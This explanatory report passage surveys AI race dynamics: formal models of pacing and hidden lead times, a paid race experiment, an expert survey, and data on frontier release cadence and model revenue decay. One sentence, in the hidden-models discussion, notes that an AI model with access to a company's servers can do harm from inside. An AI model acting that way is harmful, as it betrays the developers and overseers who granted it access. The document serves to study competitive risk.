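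A public commitment could therefore matter in this middle region even without penalties, because it can change what each firm expects. This conclusion is more hopeful than Gan's, and the difference comes mainly from whether rivals can watch each other and respond. It doesn't hold when the leading firm is already far above the safety threshold. That firm would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

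In this model, faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets firms that pace move faster, and the second effect is at least as strong.

### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that each firm's newest model stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. In this version, a firm can break an understanding to develop slowly without its rival noticing at first. By the time the rival sees the first fast-developed model and starts to race, the firm that cheated has a permanent lead. A longer delay increases both the lead and the temptation to cheat.

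Pacing fails at low hazard however short the delay, but at high hazard it can survive any delay. At intermediate hazard, it can survive delays only up to a maximum length. With the numbers from the example and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing breaks down once the hidden lead would raise the cheating developer's profit by more than about 36% over what it would earn if its rival were level with it.

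The newer model and Armstrong and colleagues' older one are about different kinds of knowledge, which is why their results seem to conflict. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know least. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice. A team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut safety, and nobody can respond afterwards. In the newer model, firms repeatedly learn how their rivals are behaving, so a firm that expects its rival to notice and retaliate has a reason not to speed up.

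Frontier AI is more like the newer formal model in this respect, because companies release many AI systems and watch one another closely. But the older worry may still apply to a final sprint, when companies believe one more step will decide the race.

The finding on hidden models is a reason to distinguish the speed of release from the speed of development. When a company releases each model promptly, its rivals can see how fast it is moving, which can help all of them go slowly. If it keeps its best model to itself for months, it may look cautious while making it harder for others to trust it. Anthropic's unreleased models of late 2026 are an example, although the company published their loss curve. Outside evaluators who examine internal models could provide the same information without a release, and Fudenberg and Koh name METR as one such evaluator.

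This formal model probably understates the problem, because it assumes that a hidden AI model earns no money and creates no danger until its developer deploys it. But OpenAI's staff used Astra to speed up their own work before customers had access to it, and an AI model with access to a company's servers can do harm from inside. A hidden lead that helps to build the next AI model would grow faster than the formal model predicts.

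### A foreign rival

The models so far treat all competitors as the same kind of player. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds a foreign competitor. In the model, a follower country starts six months behind the leader and advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. It has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so a leader that stops completely stays ahead for 12 months, twice its original lead.

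This model quantifies the argument about whether Chinese developers would keep their speed if American ones paused. In a simplified version with constant speeds, a follower that gets about 80% of its progress from the leader takes twice the original lead to catch up, while one that gets none from the leader takes exactly the original lead. For a lag of three months, roughly what Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model, catching up would take six months in the first case and three in the second. Nobody has measured the true share. Gan inferred about 80% from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take a year.

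A foreign rival removes most of the benefit of a domestic rule. If the leading country's labs adopted the common rule of 0.06%, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. The best constant research share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 57%. Some domestic rules, such as a cap on monthly risk, increase the danger. The cap slows the leader most when its models are most capable, so an unrestrained follower can catch up at that point. In Gan's scenario, such a cap raises the global probability of catastrophe to 97%.

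If the two countries agreed to pause together, their stocks of chips would keep growing, so a country that secretly restarted after two years would catch up in under six months instead of 12. The longer the pause lasted, the less time its rival would have to notice and respond. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it would prevent any agreement.

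### If one competitor is a state

A state might differ from a company in its patience and in what it hopes to win. In Gan's model of labs, patience makes little difference. A player that didn't discount the future at all would still need a 7.5% reduction in hazard to justify each month's delay, compared with 8.3% for an ordinary lab, because it would still fear losing the contest. Patience helps more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the hazard grows the longer the race continues. They suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China, though they wrote the model for two equally patient, profit-seeking firms.

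The nature of the prize matters much more. Korea wants a model that nobody can switch off, and it would get most of that benefit even if it finished well behind OpenAI. A state with this aim has little reason to race. It would behave rather like the restrained lab in Gan's calculation, and its private rivals would slow down only partly.

A state that wants a military or strategic lead is in the opposite position. In Gan's model of labs, raising the prize from half to three-quarters of the industry's value pushes every lab to the maximum research share, while lowering it to a quarter reduces that share to about 8%. In the paper on countries, Gan values strategic control at four times everything else a country gains by surviving, but acknowledges that no evidence supports the figure. Polborn finds that when players value the prize differently, they all end up at the same level of activity,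 and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. One government determined to win could therefore set the pace for companies that would prefer to go more slowly.

Other models of states also make hostility central. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain that can sometimes prevent a race, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology in return. A government could offer such a bargain more easily than a company whose discoveries are its main asset.

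None of these models includes direct competition between a state seeking strategic advantage and a company seeking profit. Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, and Gan's companion paper all model races between states. The closest to a mixed race is Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' analysis of "cautious public entry", in which a government project puts safety ahead of speed. They find that it can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly because private competitors become more careful in response.

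National AI programmes do not fit that description well. Korea's contest eliminates teams that fall behind, which rewards speed more than caution. Private companies would presumably also not take much notice of a public project unless it had a real chance of finishing first, and no national programme has come close to having one.

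## What an experiment and an expert survey found

In a simplified AI race played for money, people took about as many risks when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble didn't predict how they played. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had registered predictions that both factors would matter in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their main planned tests didn't support those predictions, so they added the analyses that produced the findings in the paper's title.

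### The race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through the online platform Prolific and paired them. Each player took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

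A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Anyone who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

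Suppose Ana and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60%, and their race ends after five rounds.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's steps so far | Ben's steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 |

Ana wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, including the prize. Because she chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, she has a 36% chance of losing everything, so her result is worth 69.4 points on average. Ben keeps 6.6 points, or about 13 pence.

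If Ana had chosen Safe in round 4 and nothing else had changed, the two would have tied, and she would have had 57 points and a 24% risk, worth 43.3 points on average. The extra Unsafe choice raised her average by 26 points, and would still have raised it by 13 if the maximum risk had been 90% instead of 60%. When half a step can decide who gets the prize, even a large risk may be worth taking, which could be why raising the maximum made no visible difference.

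### What the players responded to

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. To measure their attitude to risk, Fernández Domingos and Han had asked them beforehand to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Their choice of gamble was not significantly related to Unsafe play.

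In the version with a maximum risk of 10%, which was added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other two versions is barely significant (p = 0.049 in both cases). These differences are also hard to interpret because the three versions ran at different times and attracted different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version but only 23% in the 60% version. In regressions that control for nationality and allow for similarities within pairs, the differences are no longer significant.

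Those regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round onward. Positive coefficients mean a player was more likely to choose Unsafe. The full model has two versions, only one of which includes the player's own first-round choice.

| Factor | First-round choice left out | First-round choice included |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
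| Each step ahead, if both had just chosen Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player had just chosen Unsafe | +0.448 (p = 0.016) | +0.466 (p = 0.011) |

The first coefficient applies to players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their opponent. An Unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled their odds of choosing Unsafe next. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

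The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being a step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the model and about a quarter in the other. Only the larger effect is statistically significant, and barely so. After a round in which both players chose Unsafe, the combined coefficients imply that the leader was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. This might be because people inclined to choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which would hide some of the effect of falling behind. In that case, the data can't show how strong that effect is.

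Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a different regression, which gives each pair its own baseline. In it, the coefficient for the opponent's choice falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) and the coefficient for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064), so neither is significant at the 5% level. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs who took more risks throughout. They also caution that the regressions don't isolate the causal effect of one round's choice on the next. Copying is still the more believable of the two findings, because people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments often copy their opponent's last move too.

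### Why copying can pay

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies to explain this behaviour. *Always Safe* and *Always Unsafe* never vary. The other two copy the opponent's previous choice after an opening move, which is Safe for *Conditionally Safe* and Unsafe for *Conditionally Antisocial Safe*. Simulated players tend to adopt strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally switch at random.

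If the simulated players follow earnings closely, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe does badly at every risk level because an opponent can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead for the rest of the race and win with very little risk.

Conditionally Safe succeeds at 90% risk because it never wins against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe. It falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it never faces a setback and earns 16.6 points on average. A player who always chose Unsafe would tie with the same opponent and average only 6.8 points, because of the 90% chance of losing everything.

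When simulated players follow earnings closely, they almost never choose Unsafe at 90%, but real players still chose it more than half the time. The model fits the experiment best when simulated players respond only weakly to earnings and switch at random fairly often. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the four strategies after seeing how people played, so the fit is not an independent test of the model. However, they did expect a clearer difference at 10%, based on the model, before they ran that version.

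### Earlier races in the laboratory

Economists have run similar experiments on patent races, in which players pay to advance and the winner takes a prize. In theory, a leader should often invest more than a follower, who may have little hope of winning. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found behaviour closer to the theory. In its experiment, 94 people played 470 races and chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round. In the longer races, average effort was 1.65 for tied players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

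The followers in this experiment slowed down, whereas followers in the AI race are supposed to take more risks to catch up. The difference may be that Kassab and Xie's players had to pay for effort, so a follower could save money by giving up. In the AI race, Unsafe development was faster and earned more in every round, so a follower didn't have that reason to slow down. Frontier developers can gain speed both by buying more chips and by cutting tests. Chips are expensive, as effort was in the patent races, while cutting tests saves money, as in the AI race. A developer that falls behind might therefore spend less on research and still be tempted to test less.

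Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues that varied the amount of competition. More competition led neck-and-neck firms to invest more and lagging firms to invest less. The experiment is better evidence that competition changes the pace of research than anything from the AI race, but it doesn't cover safety.

### From players to developers

The main limitation of the AI race experiment is that every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so they can't show that people would have been more careful without an opponent or with a smaller prize. They also made Unsafe development faster by design, whereas real developers can sometimes gain speed without cutting tests.

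The copying might carry over to companies and governments, since they watch their rivals too. But players could see their opponent's choices and accumulated risk, while outsiders often can't tell how long a developer tested a model. A company might see a rival release a model quickly, assume it skipped tests, and skip some of its own. Better information about testing could prevent that mistake and might spread caution, because players were also more likely to choose Safe after their opponent did.

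The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it. A dangerous AI model can harm people who had no say in its release, so a company that ignored harm to outsiders would have less reason to be careful than the players did. Players who lost the race faced no setback, however many risks they had taken, but a developer in last place can still cause an accident.

The other differences could work in either direction. The prize was only £2, and races lasted nine or ten rounds on average. A company has far more to gain from winning, but it also has to consider its reputation, regulators and long-term customers. Frontier developers have several rivals instead of one, and the formal models give conflicting predictions about the effect of additional rivals. Second place in the game was worth only a few pence, but second place in AI development could satisfy a government that mainly wants a model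 no one else can switch off.

### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate 24 AI risks, including "competitive dynamics". They used the Delphi method, in which participants give their opinions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, also co-wrote this study, and many of its authors took part as experts.

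The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November after seeing the distribution of answers and the reasons behind them. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. They rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, and 68 of them rated competitive dynamics. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

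Experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with two other risks at the top of the list: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance (confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, compared with about 21% for each of the other two. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, and the financial loss is far easier to imagine within five years.

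Each panelist, including those who did not claim expertise in competition, also chose the three risks that worried them most. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. The specialists may have understood the danger better, or people who already worry about racing may be more likely to study it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts on a risk may be unusually concerned about it, and often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

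The survey has a more basic problem as evidence of cause, because the definition it gave the experts already included the main causal link. The definition described developers or states racing for advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", and the experts rated the harm from that process. The survey also had no question about whether competition brings releases forward, or by how much.

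Some experts explained in their comments why they believe in the link. One compared AI with the car and chemical industries and expected companies to release models even when they knew that serious harm was likely. Another raised their ratings after reading other comments and concluding that competition could lead to corner-cutting and pressure to deploy. Delphi studies are designed to let experts revise their ratings in this way, so the 68 final judgements were not independent. Testimony from staff who had seen a company drop a test because of a rival's launch would be much stronger evidence, but the published comments on competition contain none.

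Expert opinion is more useful on whether the danger can be reduced. The experts thought that "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by companies and governments would cut the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts unspecified, so each expert could imagine different policies. One expert suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company, through which they would police one another and set minimum safety standards, but was less sure that anything similar could work between countries.

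## How often frontier models are released

Developers have collectively released new models increasingly often since 2024, but a new model takes the overall lead about as often as it did then. Both findings depend on what counts as a release. For the first quarter of 2026, the commercial tracker LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* lists 51 new models, while the blog dataku (2026) counts 42. Only two models took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index that quarter.

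### What the tallies count

The table gives the average number of days between releases according to four counts. The last two rows use the release dates and scores Epoch AI publishes for its index, which run to August 13, 2026.

| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable: all public language models from ten developers | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 (to July 31) |
| Segreto: flagship models from seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to July 16) |
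| Epoch AI data: a developer's best model so far, nine developers | – | 20 | 13 | 8 (to August 13) |
| Epoch AI data: a new overall leader | – | 61 | 52 | 56 (to August 13) |

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) is a machine-generated report that nobody reviewed, and its 223 releases include many small models. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagships, treating models launched by the same developer on the same day as one. The third row counts a model only if it scored higher than all of its developer's earlier models. This excludes cheap versions and minor updates but includes some models well below the frontier. Some of the models counted also beat their predecessors by less than the error in the scores.

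The broadest counts of model releases are the least reliable. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* gives an average of about 11 releases a month, but its own monthly figures average 26. It also counts releases such as a legal edition of one of Z.ai's smaller models, so the fall in its monthly total from a peak of 59 in September 2026 to 34 in October is weak evidence of a slowdown in frontier releases.

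A definition can also be too narrow. In another dataset, Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute at release, which could exclude a leading model that was trained very efficiently.

### Developer interval and pooled interval

The *developer interval* is the time between one developer's successive releases, and the *pooled interval* is the time between successive releases by any developer. If five developers each release a model every 100 days, the pooled interval is 20 days on average. If five more developers join at the same pace, it falls to 10 days, although no developer has sped up. The pooled interval falls whenever a developer joins because the new developer's releases add to the total number per day.

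The average interval between releases across a group of developers can be misleading because it shrinks as the group grows. From January 1 to September 22, 2026, Anthropic released eight flagships and OpenAI six, or one every 19 days between them, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Ten Chinese developers released at least 28, or one every nine or ten days. As a group, they released flagships twice as often, but each Chinese developer released one about every 95 days on average, compared with every 33 days for Anthropic and 44 for OpenAI.

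New entrants account for roughly half of the recent acceleration in the Epoch AI data. The nine developers produced 18 personal bests in 2024 and were on course for about 45 in 2026. Six were already in the index in 2023, and their combined rate rose from 17 a year to 31. The other three, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai, went from one to about 15. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of entry, because those three companies had released models before Epoch AI began to score them.

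Forecasts of daily releases mostly extend the trend for all developers combined. Segreto calculates that the industry would reach one flagship release a day around 2030, but Anthropic alone would take until around 2031 and OpenAI until around 2033. These dates assume that the intervals between releases can keep shrinking as fast as they have so far.

### Which developers have sped up

Two tallies from mid-2026 found that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up their model releases relative to other developers. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) set out to test Ethan Mollick's view that AI was already helping only these two companies to ship faster. It counted six major releases from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta over the year to June. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed a sustained increase. Segreto found a similar pattern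 in the average interval between releases. Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in early 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35, while Google's lengthened in 2026.

Personal bests on the Epoch AI index show a different pattern. The figures in brackets are average intervals in days, omitted for the year a developer first appears in the index.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to August 13 |
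|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 (122) | 5 (73) | 4 (56) |
| OpenAI | 5 (73) | 5 (73) | 3 (75) |
| Google | 3 (122) | 4 (91) | 2 (113) |
| Meta | 2 (183) | 1 (365) | 3 (75) |
| xAI | 1 | 3 (122) | 3 (75) |
| DeepSeek | 2 (183) | 4 (91) | 3 (75) |
| Alibaba | 2 (183) | 3 (122) | 4 (56) |
| Moonshot | 0 | 2 | 3 (75) |
| Z.ai | 0 | 2 | 3 (75) |

Anthropic has clearly sped up. OpenAI's rate is flat with its "Pro" models included, which use more computing power for each answer. Without those models, OpenAI sped up sharply: in 2025 it released three models that beat its own previous best, and in the first seven and a half months of 2026 it released four. These counts are small for every developer, and one more release in 2026 would have cut an average interval of 75 days to 56.

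Part of Anthropic's acceleration comes from selling more kinds of model, since adding a product line shortens the average time between a company's releases. Anthropic released Opus models about every 93 days in 2025 and every 60 days in 2026, up to Opus 5.5 on September 22. That is a smaller drop than the near-halving in Segreto's figures, which also count Anthropic's other product lines.

Meta's releases are the most unevenly spaced. Meta took 257 days to get from Llama 3.1 to the larger Llama 4 model, and another 367 to get to Muse Spark, which it released on April 8, 2026. It improved on its best score 92 days later and again 27 days after that. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both missed Muse Spark and wrote that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4. SwiftAlerts lists only Llama models for Meta, so it may have tracked only that brand.

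The claim that only two companies were accelerating was partly wrong and, by August, partly out of date. xAI and DeepSeek each beat their own previous best twice between early July and mid-August. Google's long interval ended on August 13 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, reached outside developers 62 days later, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

### How often a new model takes the lead

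A count of new leaders is less affected by new companies entering the field, because a company that enters with a weaker model doesn't change the count. GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, another 16 models took the lead, with a median interval of 48 days.

There has been little sign of a trend since then. The average of the last five intervals was 58 days at the end of 2024, 48 at the end of 2025 and 41 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead. But no model beat Fable 5 for at least 65 days after that, which brings the average back to 49 or more. Keenable applied the same method to a different index and got 147 days, then 16, then 28, so the two indexes differ too much to show whether the interval has shortened.

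Using the Artificial Analysis index, the investor Tunguz found that major developers' monthly release counts had been flat since November 2025. Large gains at the frontier, of three points or more, came about three and a half months apart.

The size of the frontier's advances did change. Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 by early November 2026, compared with about 168 predicted from the earlier trend. More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, because each improvement shows up sooner. Epoch AI checked for this by connecting the scores of successive leaders with straight lines instead of steps, and its main conclusions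 held.

OpenAI supplied ten of the 13 leading models from September 2024 to June 2026. Seven of those ten overtook another OpenAI model. OpenAI may have released those seven in response to a rival close behind, but it was not trying to regain a lost lead.

### Smaller steps

Developers may release more often because they put less into each release. Segreto suspects that much of the recent drop in the time between releases came from companies that stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship, a change each company can make only once.

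OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then released seven more numbered versions in the next 13 months, up to GPT-6 Astra. Its releases seem to have become more frequent, but the version numbers exaggerate the change because OpenAI also released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Scores show better than model names whether smaller steps explain the faster pace. If they did, the gain per release should have fallen as the interval between releases shortened. OpenAI's gain fell slightly, from an average of 2.5 points in 2025 to 2.2 in 2026, counting only releases that beat its own previous best score. Anthropic sped up most clearly, but its average gain was 3.1 points in both years, so smaller steps don't explain its faster pace. However, more than a third of Anthropic's 2026 gain came from Fable 5, which belongs to a more expensive line than Opus. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 added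 only one and two points.

### Better training methods

A developer that trains more efficiently can reach a given improvement sooner. Evidence for this comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

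In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation for the jump. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that in early 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and put its spare computing power to use. If so, the jump was a single recovery and need not continue. gw is not certain of this, but treats it as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

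The jump is also weaker evidence about releases than its size suggests. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Neither Epoch AI's index nor a second capability measure shows the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively explains the mismatch by differences in how well models use a long answer to work through a problem. Better training methods have probably helped developers release more often, but the loss data can't show by how much.

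### AI that helps to build AI

AI now does a substantial part of the work at the leading companies. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had more chips. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures. A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), still describes the agents' performance as uneven.

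METR's study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), comes closer to measuring the effect on progress. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

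In its share filing, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

The timing counts against AI assistance as the main cause of faster releases. Anthropic's interval between personal bests fell most between 2024 and 2025, from 122 days to 73. According to 新智元, Anthropic reported that Claude could independently lead less than 1% of its AI research and development work as late as February 2026, and 26% by August. AI assistance could therefore explain much of the later fall, from 73 days to 56, but hardly the earlier, larger one. METR also thought other factors mattered more in late 2025.

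In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active after METR's study came out, the commenter nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the later acceleration. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused the first jump, it may also have caused the second. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

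Mollick's prediction does not distinguish well between these explanations. Alibaba and xAI also sped up their releases in 2026, which counts against the idea that only the companies with the best internal models would benefit. But AI may have helped them too, since anyone can buy a good coding agent.

### Competition in the counts

All of these explanations are compatible with strong competition. A company worried about its rivals might choose smaller steps between releases, look harder for efficient methods and hand more research to AI. Release dates don't show why companies release models at this pace or how long they held a finished model before launch.

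Segreto argues that any company that slowed down would lose its customers within a quarter, but release dates alone can't show whether customers would leave. Same-day releases are also weak evidence that competition affects timing. If the 28 personal bests of 2026 had fallen on random days, one or two pairs would have coincided by chance, and two did. Detecting an effect of competition would require knowing the companies' earlier plans, as with DeepSeek's R1, or comparing similar developers that faced different amounts of competition.

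### State-backed developers

No state-backed developer has taken the lead on Epoch AI's index, so state-backed and private developers can't be compared on the time between leading models. They can only be compared on how often each developer improves on its own work.

The clearest case in the index is the Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government funds. It released three successively better Falcon models between April and September 2023, a pace few private companies matched at the time. The third scored 14 points below GPT-4. A fourth, released eight months later, scored lower than the third, and the index lists none since.

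New models have come out more slowly in South Korea's contest. After showing A.X K1, SK Telecom had about eight months to produce a successor for the August 2026 cut. By then, most of the private developers in the Epoch AI data were improving on their own best model every two or three months. Training A.X K1 took less than a third of eight months, so the contest's schedule may have affected the pace as much as the chip shortage did.

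Chinese companies with some state money release models about as often as those without much. Z.ai, which has had state support the longest among them, had eight releases in 180 days on LM Market Cap's broad count, compared with seven for DeepSeek and nine for Meta. Before state-backed investors bought stakes in Moonshot in the spring of 2026, the company released models that beat its own previous best at intervals of 82 and 83 days. The next such model, Kimi K3, took 87 days. The investment would hardly have had time to affect K3, but Moonshot had evidently reached its steady pace without it.

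## How rivals' releases affect a model's revenue

On one large marketplace for AI models, a typical frontier model loses half of its share of revenue in about three months, mostly to newer models from other developers. This is close to Segreto's claim that a company that slowed down would lose its customers within a quarter. The figure comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, December 2026), which treats each model as a business asset and measures how fast it loses its earning power. A trained model doesn't wear out, so a fall in its earnings must come from changes around it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, by Zhang and Zhang, had already argued on theoretical grounds that rivals' progress makes existing models less valuable.

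### The marketplace and the measurements

OpenRouter resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers are mostly software developers, who can switch to another model by changing one line of code. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes. Zhang and colleagues collected 437 archived copies of its pages, added official data for the most recent weeks, and reconstructed a weekly record from February 2024 to October 2026. They estimated revenue by multiplying tokens by list prices. The record covers 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version is one fixed set of trained parameters, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet count separately.

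Zhang and colleagues compared capabilities using benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. The firm has revised its combined index so often that scores from different years aren't comparable, so they built their own index with an item-response model, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each version's capability together with each test's difficulty and how well the test separates strong models from weak ones. Versions scored on tests from several periods link the old tests to the new. On the resulting index, GPT-4o scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation across paid models. The index has a correlation of 0.95 with Epoch AI's index across 118 versions.

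A version counts as frontier if it is in the top tenth of available versions by capability in the week it enters the marketplace. This fairly loose definition includes 62 of the versions that Zhang and colleagues could follow for at least 26 weeks, far more than the 17 models that led Epoch AI's index over about the same period.

### How fast a model loses its share

The measurements start from a version's fourth week because customers need a few weeks to adopt it. After that, the median frontier version loses half of its revenue share in 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks and 96% in a year. As each version is followed over time, its share falls by an average of 0.070 log points a week, so it keeps about 93% of its share from one week to the next (e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.93).

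A model can lose market share without losing revenue if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than in its fourth week. But OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers. If the market had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

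Developers seldom respond by cutting the price of a model already on sale, and they changed the list prices of closed models in fewer than 5% of months. They usually compete by launching new versions that offer more for the money. Price cuts may be becoming more common. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) describes a price war in which OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper models and cut the prices of their most expensive ones. The price war took place in September, weeks before the marketplace record ends.

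### Who takes the share

Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the loss to newer versions from other developers. Comparing a version's share before and after each rival release doesn't work as a test of this estimate. A version's share falls by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by 0.24 in the few four-week periods without one. Versions also don't lose more share when the comparable new rival version is stronger.

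These results are only weak evidence that individual rival releases hardly matter. The quiet periods mostly come from models far from the frontier, and the test of newcomers' strength used eight-week windows that contained three comparable releases on average, so their effects overlap too much to be separated.

The four-fifths figure comes from an accounting method. A version's share equals its appeal to buyers divided by the combined appeal of all available products. Zhang and colleagues assume that a version's appeal stays constant once it is at least 26 weeks old, provided its price hasn't changed. If these older versions lose share together, combined appeal must have grown, and the researchers can attribute that growth to the products that gained share. For the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer rivals account for 84% of the lost share and the developer's own newer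 versions for 14%.

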